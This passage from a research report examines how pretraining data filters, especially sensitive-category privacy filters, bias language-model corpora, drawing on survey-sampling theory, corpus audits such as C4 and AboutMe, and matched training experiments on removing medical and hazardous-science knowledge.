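| Missing not at random: members' accounts | 50% | 77% |
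| Missing not at random: press reports | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, 50% of all kept texts and 70% of all removed texts are favourable. When the texts are missing at random, weighting recovers the true figure of 58%. Each remaining account counts three times (450/150) and each remaining report 1.22 times (550/450), which gives 3 × 120 + 1.22 × 180, or about 580 favourable texts out of 1,000.

When the texts are missing not at random, the same weights correct none of the bias, because both types of kept text are 50% favourable and so is any mixture of them. Texts could go missing this way if contented members write "our union" and mention their membership, while disgruntled ones just complain about "the union", and the filter recognises only the first kind of disclosure. The developer could not detect the problem from the kept texts alone.

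#### Groups with no data left

Weighting can't correct for the loss if the filter removes all 450 members' accounts. The weight for that group would be 450/0, which is undefined, and giving the press reports more weight can't recover what the members wrote. With the opinions from the missing-at-random case, the remaining corpus would consist of press reports that are 40% favourable, and the bias would grow to 0.45 × (40 − 80), or −18 points.

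Statisticians treat a non-zero chance of inclusion for every member of the population as a separate condition. *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes statistical software for samples drawn without random selection, lists it as an assumption. The condition can fail even when the data are missing at random in Rubin's sense, as simulations in *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) illustrate. For example, a rule may exclude a whole group because of an observed trait, regardless of its members' opinions. Knowing the inclusion probabilities doesn't help either. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) explains that everyone in the sample must have had a positive probability of inclusion, so weights based on those probabilities can represent only the kind of people who could have been included. According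 to *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018), how serious the problem is depends on the proportion of the population left uncovered and how much its responses differ from the rest, which are the two factors in the coverage formula.

Website blocklists are the most likely cause of such gaps. How much information is lost depends on whether similar texts exist elsewhere. If members of a small religious community write mostly on one forum, blocking that forum may leave only outsiders' descriptions of them in the training data.

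#### Weights in practice

The vaccine surveys show how hard weighting is even when every group has some respondents. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points, which explains part of its error. The Census survey weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence contributed to the errors. Neither survey asked about party preference, and Census agencies are not allowed to ask about it.

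They also tested the reverse, reweighting one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as Facebook did. Its overestimate rose by a point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points at the time. Better recruitment had reduced the error far more than better weights could.

The traits that would be useful for weighting may also be the ones the filter is meant to remove. For example, to restore the balance between union members and others, someone has to know which texts members wrote. A developer could count those texts before deleting them and keep only the totals, but counting still involves processing the data.

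Weighting also has drawbacks. Meng showed that uneven weights increase the error if they do not reduce the correlation. In the union example, 150 accounts would have to stand in for 450, so an eccentric account would count three times. A language model shown the same few texts repeatedly might also memorise them, which would undermine a filter meant to protect privacy.

### How a language model differs from a survey

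A survey estimates an average, whereas a language model learns which words are likely to follow others. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, drew a similar contrast for human labels, the judgements that people supply to train AI systems. Developers collect labels to learn patterns that will hold for new cases, rather than to find out what share of the population considers a post offensive. Eckman and colleagues argue that selection bias is still a risk. For example, a keen cyclist may be more willing to label photographs of cars in bike lanes and also more likely to see a violation in them. Eckman and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. Their paper is about labels, so its argument applies to pretraining text only by analogy.

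The reason data are missing matters even more for conditional patterns than for averages. The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In the missing-at-random case, a model that matched the filtered union corpus perfectly would still continue a prompt that clearly opens a member's account with a favourable text 80% of the time, as it would without the filter. Its results would differ only for prompts that leave the type of text open, because members' accounts now make up 25% of the corpus instead of 45%. In the not-at-random case, the model would also be wrong about members, producing favourable accounts 50% of the time although 68% of the original accounts were favourable.

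If no accounts remain, the model has to generalise from related text, such as newspaper quotations from members or posts by people in tenants' associations. This may work well, but it can also fail without any sign of trouble. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which lists data cleaning among the possible causes of coverage bias, warns that a model may fill gaps by overextending patterns from the dominant data and give "confidently wrong" answers.

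Evidence from simpler models supports the view that learning patterns does not in itself protect a model from selection bias. *Coverage bias in variances, associations, and total error* (2010) notes that excluding people who have only mobile phones can bias associations between variables as well as averages. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes training a model on a deliberately biased sample of political survey data to predict who voted in 2024, and shows that its method could detect the bias. These models used a handful of variables. A language model has far more context, which should help it distinguish one kind of writer from another, provided that both kinds are still in the corpus.

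Research on language models has so far looked at kinds of selection other than privacy filtering. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing examples for fine-tuning. In every comparison, across two models and three datasets, random selection matched the full dataset most closely, while methods that chose examples by difficulty covered it less well. A privacy filter also selects non-randomly, though by different criteria.

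#### The web as a population

In the union example, the "true" figure of 58% was the share of favourable texts in the unfiltered corpus, not the share of workers or of the public who think well of unions. People who write online differ from those who don't, some write far more than others, and a crawler collects only part of what they publish. Filtering therefore adds another stage of selection to a corpus that was already unrepresentative.

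A filter could therefore make a corpus more representative by accident. If 50% of the public favoured unions, removing the members' accounts would have corrected an eight-point bias, but if 65% did, it would have increased a seven-point bias to fifteen points. The formula measures only the change the filter makes. Whether that change is for the worse depends on the target population, which developers seldom state. In a conference keynote, Eckman (2025) listed two questions about adapting survey weights to AI that still needed more research: which population to weight to, and how to use the weights in training.

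Even the share of texts is only a rough guide to their influence. Every token adds a term to the pretraining loss, so a member's 2,000-word account contributes ten times as much as a 200-word news item. Developers also delete duplicates and may repeat sources they consider good. Predicting the effect on a real model would therefore require applying the coverage formula to the tokens used in training, after duplicates are removed and with repeats counted.

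#### Knowledge depends on counts

The survey formulas deal with proportions, so they give a bias of zero for a filter that deletes 40% of texts at random. For the balance of opinion, that result is correct on average. But a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, and random deletion reduces the number of times it appears. A filter can therefore reduce what a model knows without causing any coverage bias.

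Common facts appear in more texts than a model needs to learn them. The date of a famous general strike might appear in 10,000 texts, and a model would probably learn it just as well from 6,000. But suppose only three texts explain how a small union's hardship fund works. A filter that deletes 40% of texts at random removes all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three are members' accounts, and the filter independently deletes each such account with probability two thirds, the chance of losing all three is about 30%. Practical knowledge recorded mainly by the people it concerns is therefore at greater risk than facts found in encyclopedias.

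More data does help preserve rare knowledge. If a larger crawl finds ten more explanations of the hardship fund, several will probably survive the filter, even though the balance of opinion stays eight points off. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a theoretical study of passively collected data, supports Meng's conclusion that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to correct for poor sampling. That conclusion is about how representative a corpus is, and a developer who wants to protect rare knowledge still has good reason to collect more.

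#### Post-training

The proportions in the pretraining text also don't carry over directly to the finished assistant. In post-training, a developer can teach a model to set out both sides of a dispute, to avoid taking sides or to decline the question. This training could hide an eight-point shift in the base model, or outweigh it with a larger one.

Post-training has its own coverage problems because people supply many of the example answers and ratings. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. The researchers expect selection bias to matter more for ratings than for factual labels, since people with different backgrounds can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Raters might prefer an even-handed answer about unions, but they can only choose among the answers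 the model generates. If the filter has removed most of what union members wrote, those answers may leave out arguments that members would have made.

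## Audits of what filters take out of training corpora

To audit a filter, researchers compare a corpus before and after filtering, or run the filter on a sample of text and count what it flags. This gives them the retention rate for a subject or group, and therefore the excluded share in the coverage formula. Researchers do not appear to have published an audit of a sensitive-category filter. The existing audits cover filters that remove obscene or hateful language, poor writing and text in languages other than English. Those filters were not designed to remove writing about health, religion or politics, so any losses on these subjects were side effects.

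### Pages removed for a single word

Google trained its T5 model on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages. C4's developers started from an April 2019 snapshot by Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Among other steps, they deleted every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs, but also ordinary words such as "sex".

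In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 with and without its blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the average kept page. This is to be expected when a single match is enough to remove a page, since longer pages have more words that could match.

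The losses also differed by dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with other researchers' statistical model, which was built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 0.07% of pages were in African American English. Based on the removal rates, that share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist cut it by more than a third. Because the dialect model learned from tweets, it may partly have picked up informal writing, which probably contains more swear words whoever the writer is.

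For 22 groups of identity terms, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information between a term and removal:

log [p(term and removal) / (p(term) × p(removal))].

Of the terms measured, those for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to get a page removed. "Christian", "Jewish" and "Muslim" were among the least likely.

The team also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind C4's developers wanted to remove. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points in either direction.

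Dodge and colleagues sorted a larger sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, religion, law, politics and infant care. The blocklist's precision was probably higher than 31%, because it also targeted hate speech, which some of the remaining clusters contained. Religious terms scored low because the blocklist removed pages with those terms at closer to the usual rate, but the religion cluster shows that it still removed writing about religion.

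### Whose websites pass quality filters

Dodge and colleagues grouped pages by the words in them, but who wrote a page also matters for selective removal. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, learned about writers from the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023, and paired each "about" page with a random page from the same site. They sorted the sites into 50 topics and extracted the roles individual owners gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "missionary".

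The team then ran ten filters on the random pages. One used rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model to reject pages that were too short, too repetitive or otherwise unlike normal prose. Five scored pages by their similarity to reference text such as Wikipedia, and four tried to detect English. Developers set different cut-offs for such scores, so Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. They used Gopher's own cut-offs.

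Some of the results concern religion, health and politics:

| Filter | Group | Result for group | Result for all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | Medical sites | 21% removed | about 28% removed |
| Gopher rules | Self-described atheists | 16% removed | about 28% removed |
| Wikipedia language model | Church sites | 19% kept | 10% kept |
| Wikipedia language model | Medical sites | 16% kept | 10% kept |
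| Similarity to pages Wikipedia cites | Mayors | 30% kept | 10% kept |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | Self-described atheists | 31% kept | 10% kept |
| English detection (fastText) | Missionaries | 31% kept | 10% kept |
| English detection (fastText) | Youth pastors | 29% kept | 10% kept |
| Wikipedia classifier | Insurance and dental care sites | 16% removed | 10% removed |
| Wikipedia classifier | Dental assistants | 20% removed | 10% removed |

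The English detector favoured clergy and most medical sites. It disadvantaged online shops, fashion sites and property businesses the most. Pages with low English scores included many lists of product names and specifications. A missionary's page is more likely to consist of full sentences, which may explain why the detector favoured it.

Two filters can disagree even if they use the same reference text. The Wikipedia language model's ranking of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's. After adjusting for region, page length and type of owner, Lucy and colleagues found that a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier scored insurance and dental sites half a standard deviation below art sites, whereas the Wikipedia language model scored them slightly above.

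Filters also favoured some pages over others within the same occupation. If a filter favoured a role, it tended to score pages even higher when they used a lot of that role's vocabulary. In the roles it scored lowest, such vocabulary did not help or lowered the score further. The most specialised writing by a disfavoured group could therefore be the most likely to be removed, although this does not show whether the removed pages expressed different opinions.

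The published tables list only the roles with the highest and lowest rates. Activists and nurses are in the dataset but not in those tables, and trade unions have no separate topic. The study also tested each filter alone, whereas developers usually apply several in sequence.

### Men and women named in web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined the people mentioned in documents rather than the writers. They surveyed developers' reports and tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names and look up their gender and origin in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. By "post-colonial" they mean people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

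| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (Shutterstock) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
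| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and the quality filters did the reverse, so both the direction and the size of the bias depend on the filter. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the removal rates for the four groups, the Shutterstock list would lower this share to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. The word list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men but hardly changed the overall balance, because it removed so little.

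An average across all women also hides which women the filters remove most. Among the Western women in sentences that harm filters flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five in the unfiltered text. The men had much the same occupations before and after filtering. Some of the gap between men and women therefore reflects the subject the word list targets. Stranisci and Hardmeier concede that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but point out that it still reduces the representation of very specific groups.

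The quality filters could not replace the harm filters. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a harm filter had flagged, so using it instead of a toxicity filter would have raised the share of toxic text in the corpus.

The method recognises only people with a Wikidata entry. Ordinary patients and union members rarely have one, so the study leaves out most of the people Article 9 is meant to protect.

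### Sentences that readers would keep

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) extended this work to include mentions of groups as well as named individuals. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from the same Common Crawl snapshot. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar gap, with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagging 68.3% and 43.6% respectively. The other three pretraining filters did not. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), because its slurs mostly target other groups, and the two classifiers showed little difference.

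Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary web text. Suppose the four filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and a word list accounts for 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. Among flagged sentences, the word list appears to remove more about the first group (80% against 50%), but it removes a larger share of all sentences about the second (5% against 0.8%).

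The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the set. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but the rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. The denominator is therefore uncertain, and the figures are better evidence that filters disagree than of how much text about transgender people a corpus loses.

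The study's highest flagging rates were for mentions of Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them and Meta's Llama Guard 95.9%, while the toxicity classifier behind the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1%. The researchers interpret the high rates as over-flagging of a marginalised region, but rates this high could also come from a batch of near-identical pages, such as sexual advertisements that name a country.

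#### The two annotators

To find out whether people would agree with the filters, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They could also describe the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged.

The researchers sorted the students' reasons into categories. Those for keeping a sentence included:

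| Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Practical information | 76 |
| Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Representation of a group | 37 |
| Visibility of sex workers | 22 |
| First-person testimony | 16 |

One sentence described how a doctor examines a wart. Of the pretraining filters, only Dolma's classifier flagged it, and one annotator worried that filtering it out would deprive people with the condition of health information. A privacy filter should keep that sentence because it says nothing about an identifiable person. First-person testimony is harder to judge because it may disclose the writer's illness or beliefs. The student annotators were weighing harm in general, not the writer's privacy, so their answers can't settle whether a privacy filter should remove such testimony.

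The 88.5% figure has other limits. Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the true rate across a corpus could be much lower. The annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only a moderate 0.46. Two students can hardly represent the people whose writing the filters might remove, and the researchers describe the exercise as a first pass.

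They also left religion and political belief for future work because those traits are harder to find with word lists. The political reasons in the table came from the annotators' comments, not from comparing removal rates across parties or ideologies. All three guardrails flagged the paper's political example, a sentence about Democrats and asylum seekers, but none of the pretraining filters did.

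Llama Guard labelled as unsafe some of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and 33.9% of those labels were for privacy. Harm filters evidently leave much privacy-related material in place, so a sensitive-category filter would remove different text, adding to the losses found in these audits.

### Subjects in current corpora

Newer pipelines put more emphasis on quality, which they often measure with a model. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) investigated how this changes the mix of subjects. They trained small classifiers to assign each page in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl to one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They then compared the mix before and after applying two popular quality filters.

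One of these, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages by their educational value. The mix of topics it favoured resembled one that Wettig and colleagues had optimised for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The optimised mix gave much more weight to science and technology, followed by history and health, which left a smaller share for other subjects.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the benefits of FineWeb-Edu without scoring individual pages. They sampled pages to match the filtered corpus's proportions of topics and formats, and this alone gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement on benchmarks. Much of what developers call quality filtering can therefore amount to choosing topics. A health site may survive because the benchmark contains medical questions, while keeping a small union's account of a strike brings no comparable benchmark gain.

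The effect of a filter also depends on the corpus it is applied to. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared the topics of Romanian and English web text before and after selecting for educational value. The Romanian text had higher proportions of health, politics and business, while the English text had more about software. A filter that wrongly removed one political page in ten would therefore remove a larger share of the Romanian corpus than of the English one.

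Formatting rules can remove far more than the harm filters did. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan from twelve years of Common Crawl. Conventional rules on length, symbols and similar features would have kept only 32.6% of the initial 39.1 billion pages. The team dropped five rules, loosened three others, and kept 87.3%. One of the old rules discarded pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removed mathematical formulas along with garbled text.

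Li and colleagues also exempted pages on mathematics, science, technology and code from the rules, but not pages on religion or politics. They could do this because they had already labelled every page by subject, using 26 broad themes and 105 narrower categories. A model then scored the remaining pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the team removed any page that scored low on one of these. This removed about another third, leaving 23.2 billion pages. A rambling forum post about living with an illness could easily fail on writing or completeness before a privacy filter examined it.

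The measured effect of a filter depends on which filters ran before it. If earlier steps have already deleted most posts by patients, a sensitive-category filter at the end will remove few of them. The same filter would remove many if it ran first, though the final corpus might be almost identical.

### From the corpus to the model

These audits mostly measure how much text the filters remove. The coverage formula also requires the difference between the removed and the kept text, but none of the audits measured whether the removed pages about a religion or a political movement were more favourable to it than the kept pages. Anyone could make this comparison for C4, at least, because Dodge and colleagues released the corpus with and without the blocklist applied.

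Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, developed tools that could help with such audits. They searched more than three million Common Crawl documents for 97 terms describing protected traits, including religion but not political belief. One classifier identified whether a term referred to people, so that "blind date" would not count as a mention of disability. Another labeled the sentence's portrayal of the group as positive, neutral or negative.

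Udagawa and colleagues then simulated a selective filter by removing negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. In sentences about Arab people, the word "terrorist" fell to 46% of its previous rate, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became up to 12% more common. Removing text according to its attitude therefore changes the associations in a corpus, but they did not train a model on the result, citing the cost.

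Dodge and colleagues came closer to connecting a corpus with a model's behavior by comparing word associations in C4 with the answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5. They asked the model to choose between people of different ethnicities in questions such as who was a bad driver. It associated Jewish people with the positive option 67% of the time and Arab people 37% of the time. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two gaps are in the same direction, but the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown a causal link. They had no second model trained without the blocklist, so they could not measure what the filter contributed.

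Filtering did affect T5's English vocabulary, which came from the filtered corpus. The model has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex", but it can still learn the word's meaning from the two tokens together. To find out how a filter changes a model's answers, researchers have to train models on the filtered and unfiltered corpora and compare them.

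## Training experiments on what models know

Matched training runs provide the second model that Dodge and colleagues lacked. Researchers train two models with the same architecture and settings, change only the filter, and give both the same tests. If the filtered model does worse on medical questions, the filter is the likely cause, though any two runs also differ somewhat by chance. An audit can't show this effect, because a model may learn the same things from the pages that remain.

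Filtering also leaves less text to train on, so a filtered model may do worse only because it trained for fewer steps. Careful researchers replace the removed text by repeating some of what remains or adding text from a larger pool.

Researchers do not appear to have run this comparison for a filter on sensitive categories. But they have removed medical text, hazardous science, text from particular publishers, toxic language and names from training data, mostly for models that are small by current standards.

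### How many documents a fact needs

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how well models recall rare and common facts. The researchers counted the training documents relevant to each question in two quiz-like datasets. A document was relevant to a question about the city of Dante's birth if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

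Human annotators, who could read the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test for cause directly, the team sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from C4 (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that had originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all of C4. The model trained on the filtered data also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the gap.

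The two models hardly differed on rare facts, because the one trained on the full corpus hadn't learned them either. Tests on a small model can therefore miss a loss of rare knowledge that filtering could cause in a larger model, which can learn from fewer documents.

BLOOM's results allow a rough estimate for a filter that removes only some of the documents about a fact. Going from ten documents to 10,000 raised accuracy by about 30 points, or ten points for each factor of ten. If the same slope applied to a filter with retention rate r, the loss would be about

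10 × log₁₀(1/r) points.

This slope gives a loss of one point at the 78.6% retention rate in the earlier union example, two points at 60%, and ten at 10%. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the slope comes from comparing different facts in one old model. Still, they suggest that scores on a factual test would barely fall if a filter removed a fifth of the text on a subject, unless it removed nearly all the documents about particular facts.

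Collecting text elsewhere might not restore those facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A later study, *Head-to-Tail* (2023), found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B fell steadily from well-known to obscure subjects. Even on well-known subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may well recall more.

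### Removing medicine

The most relevant experiment on health is in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They wanted to know whether developers could keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, rather than how to protect privacy, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The filter was meant to spare biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical text.

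Their document filter dropped every page that a classifier labelled as medical. Their two token filters worked on words and phrases instead. One excluded only the medical tokens from the training loss and kept the rest of the page, so the model could read those tokens but did not learn to predict them. The other, called token removal, also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder so that the model could not read them.

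The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. The researchers also asked the models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers ten times rarer according to the paper's main text, and up to twenty times rarer according to a chart caption. Some answers were fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Document filtering lowered performance less than token filtering did.

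Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute, a slowdown of about 30. For token removal, the slowdown was more than 7,000.

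The gap between 30 and 7,000 probably arises because document filters keep medical passages on pages about other subjects. Models can learn a surprising amount from such passages. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases, though its developers trained it on English pages. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

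Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model. This is surprising, since larger models should learn more from the few examples that a filter misses. The filtered models improved at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from those few examples.

These results are closer to a worst case for a sensitive-category filter than a forecast of its effects. Rathi and Radford tried to remove all medical knowledge, whereas a reasonably accurate privacy filter would leave textbooks and clinical guidelines in the corpus. Removing a whole subject also required an accurate classifier. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. This makes a subject hard to erase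 deliberately, and suggests that developers are unlikely to erase medicine by accident. However, exam questions test what textbooks teach, so they would not show whether a model had lost what patients write about living with a disease.

The gaps left by a filter can also affect how a model responds to later training, including on subjects the filter did not target. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

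### Hazardous science

Two teams have tried to remove knowledge that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked on biology, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training constant by repeating a little of the text that passed the filter. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a specialised blocklist, which eliminated 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

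The filtered model scored close to chance on the targeted questions. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the model scored slightly lower on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and about the same on most other benchmarks. The team's weaker filter used a classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final stage, and this version caused no notable drop. The blocklist had removed a lot of harmless text with little effect on benchmark scores, so EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

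That conclusion is more convincing for hazardous knowledge, where a document the filter misses may be dangerous, than for health or religion. The benchmarks covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer. This is a weakness of filtering, because a search tool could supply the hazardous information that the filter had removed. A search tool could also partly make up for the loss of ordinary health information, if the relevant page is still online and the tool finds it.

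In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, the 33% relative reduction that the team reports. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose and harmless natural science did not fall significantly.

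This is better evidence that the filter spares other knowledge than that it removes the target knowledge, since the unfiltered model did little better than guessing. When the team set a stricter threshold, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most. Rathi and Radford's token filters also caused measurable collateral damage only in the subject closest to the filtered one. For a filter on religion, the closest subjects would be history, philosophy and art.

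Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of its effect on a model. Their most accurate classifier, a large language model with written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on pages that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained without any filter. The team suspects that the artificial documents used to test the classifiers differed too much from real web pages.

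### Religion, politics and the news

The experiments on hazardous science are the strongest evidence that a filter can be narrow. Hazardous science is easy to filter in one respect, because it has a specialised vocabulary. More than 90% of the documents O'Brien and colleagues checked contained too few of the listed terms to be flagged. Religious words, by contrast, appear in place names, novels, court rulings and recipes. A blocklist for religion would therefore have to remove far more text or leave out most of the words that believers use.

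O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their results apply to everything a model learns. Other teams had less success with filtering out toxic text. Models trained without it were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. They did not test this hypothesis on religion or politics.

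Both subjects include precise facts and general understanding. A filter could remove a model's knowledge of when a church was founded if few pages mention the date. A general sense of what prayer means to believers comes from a vast range of writing, so a filter might shift it but would have trouble removing it. Whether a filter also changes the opinions and stereotypes a model expresses is a separate question.

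The best evidence on political knowledge comes from a study of web-crawling opt-outs, the instructions websites use to tell crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took an educational web corpus and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained matched models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.5% without the filter and 42.8% with it.

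For a third model, the team also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, which made up roughly another 4% of the tokens. Average accuracy was 42.6%, and the model did no worse on political claims taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Fan and colleagues attribute this to republication and to other sources that carry the same facts. In the original corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page. Honouring the opt-outs reduced this share only to 0.267%, mainly because other sites had republished the newspaper's articles.

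Knowledge of details was perhaps more vulnerable. On 1,000 questions about specific events in *New York Times* articles, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5% when developers honoured the opt-outs. The researchers count this as a loss of knowledge, but a 1.4-point difference on a test of that length could easily be due to chance.

Widely reported political facts thus seem to survive the loss of the outlets that first reported them. The opt-outs removed large publishers and raised the share of personal blogs in the corpus, but a sensitive-category filter for political opinions or union membership would remove many of those blogs. Few other sites copy a shop steward's account of a workplace dispute the way they copy newspaper articles.

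### Excluded sources and biomedical knowledge

Medicine was the only subject in which Fan and colleagues found a fairly clear drop in performance from excluding sites that had opted out. They took models trained only on permitted pages and added documents from opted-out medical sites to the last stage of training. The table compares these models with ones that continued training on permitted pages alone.

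| Total training | Test | Permitted pages only | With medical sites added |
|---|---|---|---|
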